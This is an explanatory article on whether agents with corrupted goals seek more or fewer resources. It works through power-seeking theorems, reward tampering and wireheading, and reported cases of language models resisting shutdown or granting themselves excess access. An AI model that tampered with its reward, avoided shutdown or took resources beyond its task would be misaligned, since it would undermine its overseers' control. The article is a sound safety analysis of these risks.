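# Do agents with corrupted objectives seek more resources or fewer?

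## What is a corrupted objective, and what counts as seeking resources?

A corrupted objective is a goal that differs from the one an agent used to have, or from the one its designers intended. An agent is anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal, such as a person, a company or a chess program. Its goal can go wrong while its skills stay intact. Researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm, disagree about what such an agent would do. Some expect it to gather money, computing power and control, and to resist being switched off. Others expect it to need very little, like an addict with an unlimited supply. The evidence comes from theorems about power-seeking, the economics of addiction, and experiments on learning programs and on language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots.

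### The parts of an agent

Much of the technical work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to get as high a score as it can. Suppose the owner of a warehouse robot wants parcels in the right loading bay and gives the robot one point per parcel delivered. These points are the robot's reward. The reward function is the rule, usually a piece of software, that turns events in the warehouse into points. In this case, it gives one point each time the scanner at a bay reads a barcode. The robot's policy maps each situation (battery low, aisle blocked, parcel in hand) to an action. Training adjusts the policy until it earns many points.

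Points that arrive later usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a point that arrives k steps from now counts as γᵏ points today, and the robot maximises the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ at 0.9, a parcel ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of a parcel now. With γ at 0.99, it is worth about 0.90. Discounting affects the value of resources because a spare battery takes time to get and only helps the robot earn points afterwards.

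Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task itself. The robot's observed reward counts scans, while its intended reward would count parcels in the right bay. The goal the policy learns in training may differ from both. If every bay in the training warehouse had a green door, the robot may have learned to carry boxes to green doors. This learned goal is the one that matters for resource-seeking, because it steers the robot's behaviour. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a short online guide, similarly distinguishes changing an agent's reward function from changing its final goal. Changing the robot's reward function would leave it heading for green doors until further training changed the policy.

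### Three routes to corruption

Tampering is a deliberate change to an agent's reward, reward function or goal, by the agent or by someone else. A rival's technician might edit the robot's software so that it earns points for parcels that go missing. The robot might also edit its own software if its policy has come to favour whatever raises the score.

Drift is gradual and unplanned. Suppose the owner retrains the robot every night on the day's records, and the records from the busy season consist mostly of short trips with light boxes. After some months the robot leaves heavy parcels on the shelf. Language models can drift within a single run, without retraining. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of agents built on such models, found that all of them drifted more in settings that demanded adaptation over long periods and put pressure on the original goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026),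 newer agents ran a simulated hedge fund and kept to their instruction to maximise profit even under pressure. But when their working record began with a weaker agent's drifting behaviour, they often adopted the drift instead of correcting it.

Proxy capture is the pursuit of a measurable stand-in for the goal after pursuing it has stopped serving the goal. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot whose objective is to minimise visible clutter, which could lead it to hide things under tables and in the wrong cupboards. The warehouse robot's stand-in is the scan. As long as scans and deliveries go together, a robot that pursues scans appears to work correctly, and the fault shows only when it finds a way to get scans without making deliveries.

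### Hacking, tampering and wireheading

Four overlapping terms describe how an agent can obtain reward that its designers did not mean it to have.

| Term | What the agent does | The robot's version |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Gets high reward in a way the designers did not intend, often with every part working as built | Passes one parcel under the scanner forty times |
| Input tampering | Feeds the reward function false information | Holds printed barcodes up to the scanner |
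| Reward-function tampering | Changes the rule that assigns reward | Edits "one point per scan" to "a thousand points per scan" |
| Wireheading | Sets its own reward signal directly | Writes the largest possible number where the points arrive |

Papers define wireheading differently. Everitt and colleagues treat it as a kind of reward-function tampering, and they don't count ordinary gaming of a badly written rule as tampering. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) similarly separates hacking and gaming from wireheading and reward tampering. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) instead uses wireheading for any interference with the measurement of reward and counts it as a subset of reward hacking. The narrow sense in the table is the most useful for a question about resources, because what an agent still needs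 from the world depends on exactly where it interferes with its reward.

Two toy worlds from Everitt and colleagues show that tampering can leave an agent with more to collect or with nothing to collect, although the researchers built them to illustrate tampering, not to study resources. In both, an agent on a small grid is supposed to push diamonds into a goal area. The first world has tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between minus one and plus one. An agent that maximises its reward sets both to plus one and then pushes rocks as well as diamonds into the goal area. In the second world, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view. It earns the most reward by filling its view with fakes and walking to the goal area, so it needs no real diamonds.

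### The argument that almost any goal needs resources

The classic argument for expecting resource-seeking is about AI systems in general, not just those with corrupted objectives. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a talk on the same material, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess while switched off, so being switched off is a very bad outcome by its own measure. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, matter and free energy, because these help with almost every goal, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid harming others in the process.

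*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) sets out the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things, including survival, an unchanged goal, better technology and more resources, would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom adds that an agent without an easy way to acquire resources may use up more than it gains by seeking them, and that an agent that arrives after its competitors have claimed everything may have nothing to expand into.

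### Why the argument does not settle the matter

If the argument holds for almost every goal, it holds for both the original goal and the corrupted one. Both versions of the warehouse robot can use more batteries, but we can't yet conclude which version will take more.

A small piece of mathematics shows how little the general point delivers. Let Π₁ be the set of policies open to an agent now and Π₂ a larger set that contains all of Π₁. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that the best expected value attainable from Π₂ is at least as high as the best from Π₁, provided the old options stay available at no extra cost and keep their values. Free options never hurt an agent that can pick the best one. The inequality is true of any objective, and it allows the gain to be zero. Real acquisition also takes time, may change the surroundings and may provoke a response, so an agent with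 objective G has reason to acquire a resource only when

V_G(with the resource) − V_G(without it) > c_G,

where V_G is the value it can expect to achieve and c_G is what the acquisition costs it. Every term carries the subscript G. Corruption can alter the gain, the cost or both, in either direction.

Critics of the convergence thesis argue that resources can be useful without being worth pursuing. Gallow observes in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billion dollars would help most people with their aims, yet few set out to become billionaires, because they would have to give up more than the money is worth to them. Gallow also imagines a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be irrational for that machine because it would delay the milk. If someone tampered with the warehouse robot and left it with a goal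 of that sort, it would seek fewer resources than before.

Corruption can also remove an agent's restraints on taking resources. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Restraints like these are part of an objective. If corruption deletes them, the agent loses a reason not to take resources, even though resources are no more useful to it than before. The owner's original goal for the robot might include leaving the chargers free for other machines. If corruption removes that condition but keeps the one point per parcel, the robot has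 reason to occupy every charger in the building.

Tarsney (2025) defends a version of the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, but finds that we cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they bring without substantive information about its final goals. The thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. For most corrupted agents, then, we have to base much of our prediction on the content of the new goal.

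### The comparison with an intact agent

A claim that corruption raises or lowers resource-seeking is a claim about two agents. The intact agent is the comparison case: the same abilities and the same surroundings, with the original objective. Write R(G, a, e) for the resources that an agent with objective G and abilities a gathers in surroundings e, and G′ for the corrupted objective. The effect of corruption is

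Δ = R(G′, a, e) − R(G, a, e).

A positive Δ means that corruption raised the appetite. Only the objective changes between the two terms, and real cases seldom oblige.

Whatever corrupts the goal may also damage the agent's abilities. An observer then sees R(G′, a′, e), where a′ is the weakened abilities, and may conclude that the agent wants fewer resources when it is only less able to get them. Everitt and colleagues cite 1950s experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate their own brains, and neglected food and sleep. Such a rat gathers little food, but it is hard to tell how much of that is due to a changed goal and how much to exhaustion. In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, an agent pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded, and *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) stresses that it stays competent, whereas other failures would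 leave it acting at random. Thorstad describes one such agent, which learned in training to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

The other main confound is that an agent with an intact objective may already seek a lot of resources. Omohundro's chess robot pursues the objective its designers intended, and Omohundro argues that it will steal resources to do so. Corruption could make that robot seek far fewer resources but not many more, while the reverse is true for a robot that fetches milk. The same corrupted agent can therefore seek more resources than one intact agent and fewer than another, so its hoarding is little evidence about the effect of corruption until we know what the same agent would have done uncorrupted.

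### What counts as a resource, and how researchers measure the appetite

Resource-seeking means acting to gain or keep things that are useful for many goals, such as money, computing power, energy, access, or continued operation. Resources for production, such as a second trolley for the robot, help an agent achieve more of its goal. Resources for protection, such as a hidden backup of the robot's software, keep what it has achieved from being taken away. The amount an agent seeks of each can change independently, so a corrupted goal that needs almost nothing for production may still give the agent a reason to seek resources for protection. Bostrom considers a superintelligence that cares only about what happens in one small region of space, such as its home planet. It could still have reason to harvest the rest of the cosmos, partly to calculate better uses of the region and partly to build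 ever stronger defences around it.

Income also differs from accumulated holdings. If a robot starts drawing twice as much electricity and uses all of it, its income has doubled but its stored charge hasn't grown, so a study that measures only stored charge will miss the increase. Rising output doesn't prove that an agent has acquired more resources either, because it may be using what it already has more efficiently. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) treats the drive to use resources efficiently as separate from the drive to acquire them.

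Studies of AI systems measure holdings, rule-breaking access, shutdown avoidance or stated wishes. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) measures the first two together by putting seven leading language models in charge of a simulated computer system. The researchers define the minimum access and resources that each job requires and count what a model takes beyond it. For example, a model asked to create an account that can only read log files exceeds the minimum if it also grants itself unlimited administrator rights. Over 2,800 tasks, the rate of such behaviour ranged from 0 to about 5 percent per model after correction against human judgements. When the prompts explicitly called for power-seeking, the test detected it every time. These models were not deliberately corrupted, so the figures provide a baseline for intact agents but do not measure Δ. Applying the test to a corrupted agent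 would also need care, since the minimum for the assigned job may be far from the minimum for the goal the agent actually pursues.

Shutdown avoidance and stated wishes are harder to interpret. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reviews questionnaires in which models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown, and trials in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. In the study's own experiment, a small model chooses between the words KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios, and a preference for KEEP does not demonstrate that the model has any objective of preserving itself. Similarly, the models that interfered with shutdown in the trials may have done so only to finish the task.

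## What do power-seeking theorems imply for a randomly changed objective?

Theorems about power-seeking avoid some of the difficulty of measuring how much an agent seeks power, because a mathematician can hold the agent's abilities and surroundings fixed and vary only its goal. The best-known theorems consider all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different outcomes, and concern the share of these goals for which staying in operation is the best choice. If an accident scrambled an agent's goal at random, the agent would probably avoid shutdown afterwards, whatever it did before. This would be a large increase in power-seeking for an agent that used to accept shutdown, and a slight decrease for one that always avoided it.

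### States, actions and dead ends

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and the action the agent picks. For the warehouse robot, a state might record its location, battery level and cargo. A reward function gives each state a number.

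The main example has eight states. From the start, the agent can take one of three exits. One leads to a state it can never leave, which can represent being switched off. The other two lead to rooms that it can't leave either, but where it still has choices. The right-hand room has two places where the agent can stay permanently, and it can cross from one to the other. The left-hand room also has two places, but the agent can stay in only one of them and must step straight back if it visits the other.

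### POWER as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they write their measure of it in capitals. For a state s and a discount factor γ,

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ · E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

Here V\*(s) is the largest discounted sum of rewards the agent can get starting from s under a reward function R. E is an average over many reward functions, for instance those that give every state an independent random reward between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent cannot control it. The weights γ + γ² + γ³ + … add up to γ/(1−γ), so the fraction in front turns the sum into an average per step.

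At the dead end, the agent receives the same reward R(s) at every later step. V\*(s) − R(s) is then γ/(1−γ) times R(s), the fractions cancel, and POWER is the average of a random number between 0 and 1, which is 1/2. In the right-hand room, an agent at one of the two lasting places can stay put or cross over at the next step, so it can get the larger of two random rewards at every later step. The larger reward averages 2/3, so the state's POWER is 2/3. With n lasting places one step away, the same reasoning gives n/(n+1). In the left-hand room, the agent can collect the second place's reward only every other step, so the POWER of the place where it can settle is between 1/2 and 2/3, or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

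POWER is a property of a state and does not depend on any particular agent's goal. Corrupting the robot's goal therefore does not change the POWER of any state, only where the robot chooses to go.

Agents do not always choose the state with more POWER. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the move to the state with less POWER is optimal with probability 2/3. For most goals in that example, collecting extra options is a detour. Predicting what agents will do therefore requires counting the goals for which a move is best, as well as measuring POWER.

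### What "most reward functions" means

POWER is an average over reward functions, so it depends on which ones we include. If we include only the function that rewards staying in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues use orbits to get results that don't depend on this choice. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions we can get by reassigning its reward values among the states. With eight states, a function that gives 1 to one state and 0 to the rest has an orbit of eight members, while a function with eight different values has an orbit of 40,320.

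Thorstad works through one orbit in this eight-state world. The agent values the dead end at 3, the two places in the left-hand room at 2 each and the two in the right-hand room at 1 each, so it shuts itself down. A patient agent goes right if we swap the 3 with a value in the right-hand room, and left if we swap it with a value in the left-hand room.

Turner and colleagues say that a statement holds for "most" reward functions when, in every orbit, it is true for at least as many members as it is false for. They prove that going right beats going left for most reward functions by swapping rewards. If left is strictly better under some reward function, exchanging the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their right-hand counterparts makes right strictly better, because the right-hand room allows everything that the left-hand room allows and one thing more. Different functions give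 different swapped functions, so those that favour left cannot outnumber those that favour right. This result holds at every discount factor.

Their result on shutdown assumes a very patient agent, one that maximises its average reward over the long run, so only where it ends up matters. The dead end is the best place to finish only if it is better than all three places in the two rooms where the agent can settle. This is true for at most a quarter of the ways of assigning eight different rewards. In larger worlds the share is smaller. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, an arcade game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. When a ghost is to the left, going left ends the game at once, while the other directions leave thousands of possible endings open.

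"Most" here means most members of an orbit, each counted equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members are more likely to arise than others, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

### Agents that someone can retarget

Real agents rarely act optimally, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the counting argument doesn't require them to. They simplify Pac-Man to three final outcomes: a ghost kills the player immediately, or the player survives and ends up with a cherry or an apple. Suppose the agent values these outcomes at 10, 5 and 0, in any of the six possible orders. The table shows the agent's chance of survival for each order under three decision rules. A maximiser takes the outcome with the highest value, a minimiser takes the one with the lowest, and a satisficer picks at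 random among the outcomes worth at least 3.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser survives | Minimiser survives | Satisficer survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The maximiser survives in four of the six cases. So does the minimiser, even though it always picks the outcome its objective values least. The satisficer also survives two thirds of the time on average. All three rules choose outcomes only by their value, so each outcome is chosen equally often across the six cases, and two of the three outcomes require survival.

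Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable if rearranging its settings can switch its choice from one set of outcomes to another. Write A for the set that contains only death, and B for the set that contains the cherry and the apple. The procedure is retargetable n times over if, for every setting that leads to A, there are n rearrangements that lead to B instead, and no two of these rearranged settings coincide. In Pac-Man n is 2, because we can swap the value of death with that of the cherry or that of the apple. Every setting that leads to A thus brings with it n separate settings that lead to B, so in every orbit

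(number of settings that favour B) ≥ n × (number of settings that favour A).

So at least n/(n+1) of the settings in any orbit favour B, if ties count as favouring B. This result confirms a conjecture that Turner and colleagues had left open. If the right-hand exit opens up 500 times as many options as the left-hand one, then for every reward function that favours left, at least 500 favour right.

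A procedure that walks into the ghost whatever its settings isn't retargetable, so scrambling its goal wouldn't change its behaviour. An agent can also fail to be retargetable because it lacks skill. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN explored too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the reward for treasure in other rooms could not send it there. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable. If they are right, the same corruption could redirect a strong agent but barely change a weak one's behaviour.

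The effect also depends on whether the corruption scrambles the value the agent places on actions or on the situations they lead to. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down. If the agent values actions for their own sake, a random reshuffle ranks climbing down first only one time in five, so the agent usually dies. If it values the situations it ends up in, most reshuffles favour the ladder, because most of the game lies beyond it. Similarly, a robot whose preferences for left and right turns were scrambled would be more likely to hit a wall than to protect its power supply.

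### The reshuffled goal against the goal it replaced

Neither paper compares a changed goal with the goal it replaced. Their counts allow the comparison if we assume that the corruption is equally likely to pick any of the possible reassignments. We infer what follows from the theorems; Turner and his co-authors do not state it.

Take the maximiser in Pac-Man. Whichever row of the table describes its original goal, a random reshuffle puts it in one of the same six rows, and in four of them it survives. The chance that survival is optimal after the reshuffle is therefore 2/3 whatever the starting goal. Let s be the intact agent's chance of choosing survival. The effect of corruption on that chance is

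Δ = 2/3 − s.

If an agent valued death most (s = 0), corruption raises its chance of avoiding shutdown from 0 to 2/3. If it valued one of the fruits most (s = 1), corruption lowers that chance from 1 to 2/3. In a group where half the intact agents avoid shutdown, corruption raises the rate from 1/2 to 2/3.

One of the six rows is the original goal, so a reshuffle sometimes changes nothing. If we exclude that row, survival is optimal with probability 4/5 for the agent that used to prefer death and 3/5 for the agent that used to prefer a fruit. The two effects grow in size to +4/5 and −2/5, but their directions stay the same.

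In a world where the choice is retargetable n times over, 2/3 becomes n/(n+1):

Δ ≥ n/(n+1) − s.

| n | n/(n+1) | Intact rate 0 | Intact rate 0.5 | Intact rate 0.9 | Intact rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | +0.667 | +0.167 | −0.233 | −0.333 |
| 10 | 0.909 | +0.909 | +0.409 | +0.009 | −0.091 |
| 500 | 0.998 | +0.998 | +0.498 | +0.098 | −0.002 |

The theorem gives a lower bound, so an increase may be larger than the table shows and a decrease may be smaller. The figures are exact for a maximiser with one shutdown outcome and n other outcomes, all with different values. When values tie, the bound counts the tie as survival, so an agent that breaks ties in favour of shutdown could fall below it.

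As survival opens up more options, the possible increase approaches 1 and the possible decrease approaches 0. In a rich environment, a random reshuffle can therefore make an agent much more inclined to avoid shutdown, but hardly any less inclined. The increase is largest for agents that accept shutdown, which are the ones designers would most like to have. If the warehouse robot's owner has given it a goal that favours switching off on request, almost any reshuffle will remove that preference. Omohundro's chess robot already resists being switched off, so it can hardly get worse on this measure.

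However, this measure only covers whether an agent keeps itself running, not how much it takes afterwards. An agent that stays on to get a single apple counts the same as one that stays on to get every pellet in the maze. Assuming that every reshuffle of the goals is equally likely is also a strong assumption, since training makes some goals much more likely than others. Thorstad also objects that the count reverses if we model shutdown as a large network of states instead of a single state.

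### A theorem with resources in it

Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. An older paper, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), models resources directly. Its model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent takes an action in every region, and each region changes according to its own state and the action taken there. The agent divides a stock of resources, which can include fuel, machines and technology, among the regions, and each region's share determines what the agent can do there. An action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. The agent's score is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region. Regions affect one another only through the shared stock.

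Suppose the warehouse robot's goal doesn't mention the workshop next door, so that every state of the workshop is worth the same to it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that at least one of the robot's best overall strategies still takes resources from the workshop if a "cheap lunch" exists there and needs only resources that the robot isn't using elsewhere. A cheap lunch is a plan within one region that never leaves the agent with fewer resources than it put in and at some point produces new ones. The term is meant to capture activities such as building solar panels, which eventually return more resources than they use.

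That result leaves open whether the robot has to take them, which depends on whether they are useful. Let u be the best score the robot can reach in the other regions without the workshop's resources, and v a score it can reach with them. If v is greater than u, every optimal strategy takes something from the workshop. The result survives a limited amount of concern for the workshop. If the best and worst states of the workshop differ in value by d, the robot still takes resources from it whenever

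v − u > d.

This is a version of the earlier condition for acquiring a resource, that the gain must be larger than the loss, as the agent measures them. The cheap lunch removes the material loss, and d is the most the robot could lose by spoiling the workshop.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorem with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. A bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means burnt. Burning a 0 or a 1 permanently uses up the bit and yields one unit of energy, which is enough to turn a 0 into a 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, and gives each region a weight. If a region has weight zero, the agent burns all its bits or all but one, provided that the other regions contain at least as many 0s as this region has bits. The agent also interferes with a region that has positive weight, burning its bits or setting them to 1 until at most one 0 is left, which may be far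 from what the region's inhabitants would want.

This toy world can also be used to compare intact and corrupted goals directly, though Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't do so. Suppose the workshop is a row of three 1s and the warehouse is a row of three 0s. The intact robot gives each 1 in the workshop a weight of 2 and each 1 in the warehouse a weight of 1. Its best plan is to burn one warehouse bit and use the energy to set another, for a score of 7. It leaves the workshop alone because burning a bit there would lose 2 points and gain at most 1.

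If corruption reduces the workshop's weight to zero, the robot burns all three workshop bits and sets all three warehouse bits to 1. It uses three units of energy where the intact robot used one, so Δ is +2. If corruption instead reduces the warehouse's weight to zero, the only region the robot cares about is already perfect, so it needs no energy and Δ is −1. It could still burn the warehouse bits without lowering its score, but it would have no reason to. Each corruption removes one region's weight and leaves the other's unchanged, yet the first increases the robot's need for energy and the second reduces it.

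A random reshuffle across regions can also change which places an agent spares. Suppose the intact robot protects the workshop and ignores a similar yard outside, and corruption swaps the two. The robot then strips the workshop and spares the yard. Its total consumption may be the same as before, but the people in the workshop are worse off. If designers chose the original goal to protect the places people depend on, most random changes would expose some of those places, whether or not the agent wanted more overall. The model therefore better supports the claim that random corruption puts people's resources at risk than the claim that it makes an agent want more in total.

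Benson-Tilsen and Soares think a powerful agent would pose a real danger. They point out that a square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day and carries on average around a hundred million joules of chemical energy in living matter. Richer sources elsewhere in space wouldn't make the agent leave the Earth alone, because it could use both. It would trade with people as long as trade brought in more than force would.

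These conclusions assume that the agent finds the best available strategy, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit amounts to near-omniscience. They also assume that the world is finite, that its regions are independent, and that extra resources never hurt the agent. In the model, the agent stands outside the world it acts on, so its own destruction is represented only crudely. The model treats other agents only as features of a region, whose responses the agent can predict. The score depends only on the final state, so a delay matters only if it changes that state. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Gallow's machine, whose goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible.

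## Do the theorems hold for small or non-random corruption?

Most real corruption is not random. Training specifies a goal well in familiar situations and poorly elsewhere, drift changes it gradually, and someone who tampers with it usually intends a particular change. Later theorems cover some of these cases. A goal that has changed only in unfamiliar situations can still make an agent much more likely to avoid shutdown. A slight change to the whole goal doesn't alter the decision of an agent that strongly preferred shutdown, but it can reverse the decision of a patient agent that only slightly preferred shutdown. Deliberate corruption can make an agent either more or less likely to avoid shutdown.

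### A goal that changes only in unfamiliar situations

Training tests an agent's goal only in the situations it encounters. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore divide the states of a Markov decision process into those the agent visits during training and those it doesn't. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's actions in the visited states are the best available. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin lay at the end of every training level, so the set includes both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end.

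Suppose the trained agent arrives in a new state, from which it can reach only other new states. One action shuts it down and pays the reward for shutdown once. The other actions lead to states that include some the agent can return to again and again, which Krakovna and Kramar call recurrent. The value of a recurrent state depends on how many visits it allows, with later visits discounted. If the agent reaches the state after d steps and then stays there, the discounted number of visits is

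V = γᵈ⁻¹ + γᵈ + γᵈ⁺¹ + … = γᵈ⁻¹/(1−γ).

A charging bay ten steps away counts as 3.9 visits when γ is 0.9, but only 0.7 when γ is 0.8.

If γ is 0.9 and the warehouse robot gets 5 points for shutdown and 1 point per visit to the charging bay, the bay is worth 3.9 points in total, so the robot shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, shutdown is worth 1 point and the bay 19.4, so the robot stays on. The same swap works for every recurrent state with V above 1. Neither shutdown nor the charging bay came up in training, so Krakovna and Kramar count both goals as compatible with training. With n such recurrent states, the choice is retargetable n times over, so at least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. A more patient agent has more recurrent states with V above 1, which raises n.

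Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions. The agent learns a goal during training, and training picks that goal at random from the set of goals compatible with it. The sets of states and actions are finite, no reward is negative, and the discount factor is high. The agent can't get from the new state back to any state it saw in training.

The result can serve as a model of an objective that changes only outside the training data, although Krakovna and Kramar don't compare the trained agent with an intact one. Let the intact agent pursue the training reward function everywhere, and the corrupted agent a random member of the compatible set. In familiar states the two behave alike, so Δ is zero. In the new state,

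Δ ≥ n/(n+1) − s,

where s is again the intact agent's chance of avoiding shutdown. This is the same bound as for a complete reshuffle. If there are ten suitable recurrent states and the intact robot would have shut down, the corrupted robot stays on with a probability of at least 91 percent. No test confined to familiar situations would have revealed the difference.

The weakest assumption is that a trained system's goal in new situations is entirely random. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) imagines someone finding an unattended albino snake for the first time. The person could steal it, kill it, or use it to frighten children, but the number of bad options hardly lowers the chance that a decent person walks away, because experience with theft and other animals is enough of a guide. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems also learn general features of situations, so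 a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. A model that has learned to honour shutdown requests may also honour them in new situations. Thorstad grants that current training may include too few such requests, and that adding more could improve safety.

A simple extension of the bound shows what this objection does to the comparison. Suppose training carries the original goal over to the new situation with probability q, and otherwise leaves the goal to chance. Then

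Δ ≥ (1−q) × (n/(n+1) − s).

When q is 0.99, the lower bound on the probability that the robot stays on falls from 91 percent to 0.9 percent. This makes the effect much smaller but doesn't change its direction, provided that the remaining errors are random.

### How much a slight change can do

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, ask whether an agent that shuts down in one decision problem will also shut down in a similar one. They measure similarity with a bisimulation metric. Two states are close if each action earns nearly the same reward in both and leads, with nearly the same probabilities, to states that are themselves close:

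d(s₁, s₂) = largest value, over all actions, of [c_R × (difference in reward) + c_T × (difference in destinations)].

The weights c_R and c_T are positive and add up to 1. The difference in destinations is the least work needed to turn one set of probabilities into the other, counting both how much probability moves and how far. The distance between two problems is the largest gap between any state in one and the nearest state in the other.

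Suppose every policy within ε of the best one in the original problem reaches shutdown in N steps or fewer on average. Gunter and colleagues prove that in any sufficiently similar problem, every policy within ε/2 of the best reaches shutdown in N+1 steps or fewer on average. The more similar the problems are required to be, the closer this bound gets to N. The proof assumes that no other state closely resembles shutdown.

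The metric covers the whole decision problem, so a small change may affect the rewards, the consequences of actions, or both. Corruption of the objective changes only the rewards. If it changes no reward by more than η, it changes any policy's discounted total reward by at most η/(1−γ), and the gap between two policies by at most twice that. An agent that preferred shutdown by more than 2η/(1−γ) before the corruption will therefore still prefer it afterward. This margin is 20η when γ is 0.9 and 200η when γ is 0.99.

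Patient agents' decisions are thus the easiest to reverse. When γ is 0.99, the charging bay ten steps away is worth 91 times the reward for one visit. If shutdown gives 5 points and each visit to the bay gives 0.05, the bay is worth 4.6 points and the robot shuts down. If drift raises the reward per visit to 0.06, the bay is worth 5.5 points and the robot stays on. Drift from 0.06 to 0.05 would make the robot shut down. Slight corruption therefore often has no effect on shutdown, but the effect can be as large as +1 or −1 when the intact agent was close to indifferent.

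A small error in the objective matters most when the agent can collect the mistaken reward repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a simple environment in which an agent slightly confuses a state's reward with its value, meaning the reward the agent can expect from that state on. The agent then performs very poorly by the original measure. This happens when states with high reward are hard to revisit and some states with low reward but high value are easy to revisit.

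Gunter and colleagues point out several limits to their theorem. The change it permits may be too small to matter in practice. An agent that resists shutdown for a while and then gives in still satisfies their definition of safety, as does one that behaves badly but has a one in N chance of shutting down at every step. The method also requires a known reward function, so it doesn't help when the agent has learned some other goal that nobody has identified.

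The requirement that nothing else resembles shutdown is essential. Gunter and colleagues construct a state in which an agent "plays dead". One action there gives the agent a reward of δ and returns it to activity with probability δ. Otherwise, the agent stays in that state. When δ is tiny, the metric places this state very close to shutdown. With δ at 0.001, the agent would stay there for about 1,000 steps on average before becoming active again. But however small δ is, no near-optimal policy in the altered problem ever reaches real shutdown.

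That example is closer to a faulty off switch than to a corrupted goal. The alteration redirects every route that used to end in shutdown to the look-alike state, so the agent couldn't shut down even if its goal favored doing so. Changing only the goal could have a similar effect if the look-alike state already existed. If the warehouse robot has a standby mode, and its goal ranks being off and being on standby equally, then adding any reward for standby, however small, would keep it from switching off completely.

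Gunter and colleagues prove a limit on how fast a language model's probability of shutdown can fall as its inputs shift slightly, for example when a user rewords a request. The model and its objective stay fixed, so the result concerns a change in the model's surroundings rather than corruption of its objective.

### Corruption with a definite aim

A tamperer can choose a change whose effect on shutdown is predictable, such as reversing the agent's goal. Suppose a tamperer swaps the maximiser's most and least valued outcomes in the three-outcome version of Pac-Man. If it valued death most, it now survives, and Δ is +1. If it valued death least, it now seeks death, and Δ is −1. If death was in the middle, it survives before and after, so Δ is 0. These effects cancel out across all possible starting goals, so an average over goals would not show them.

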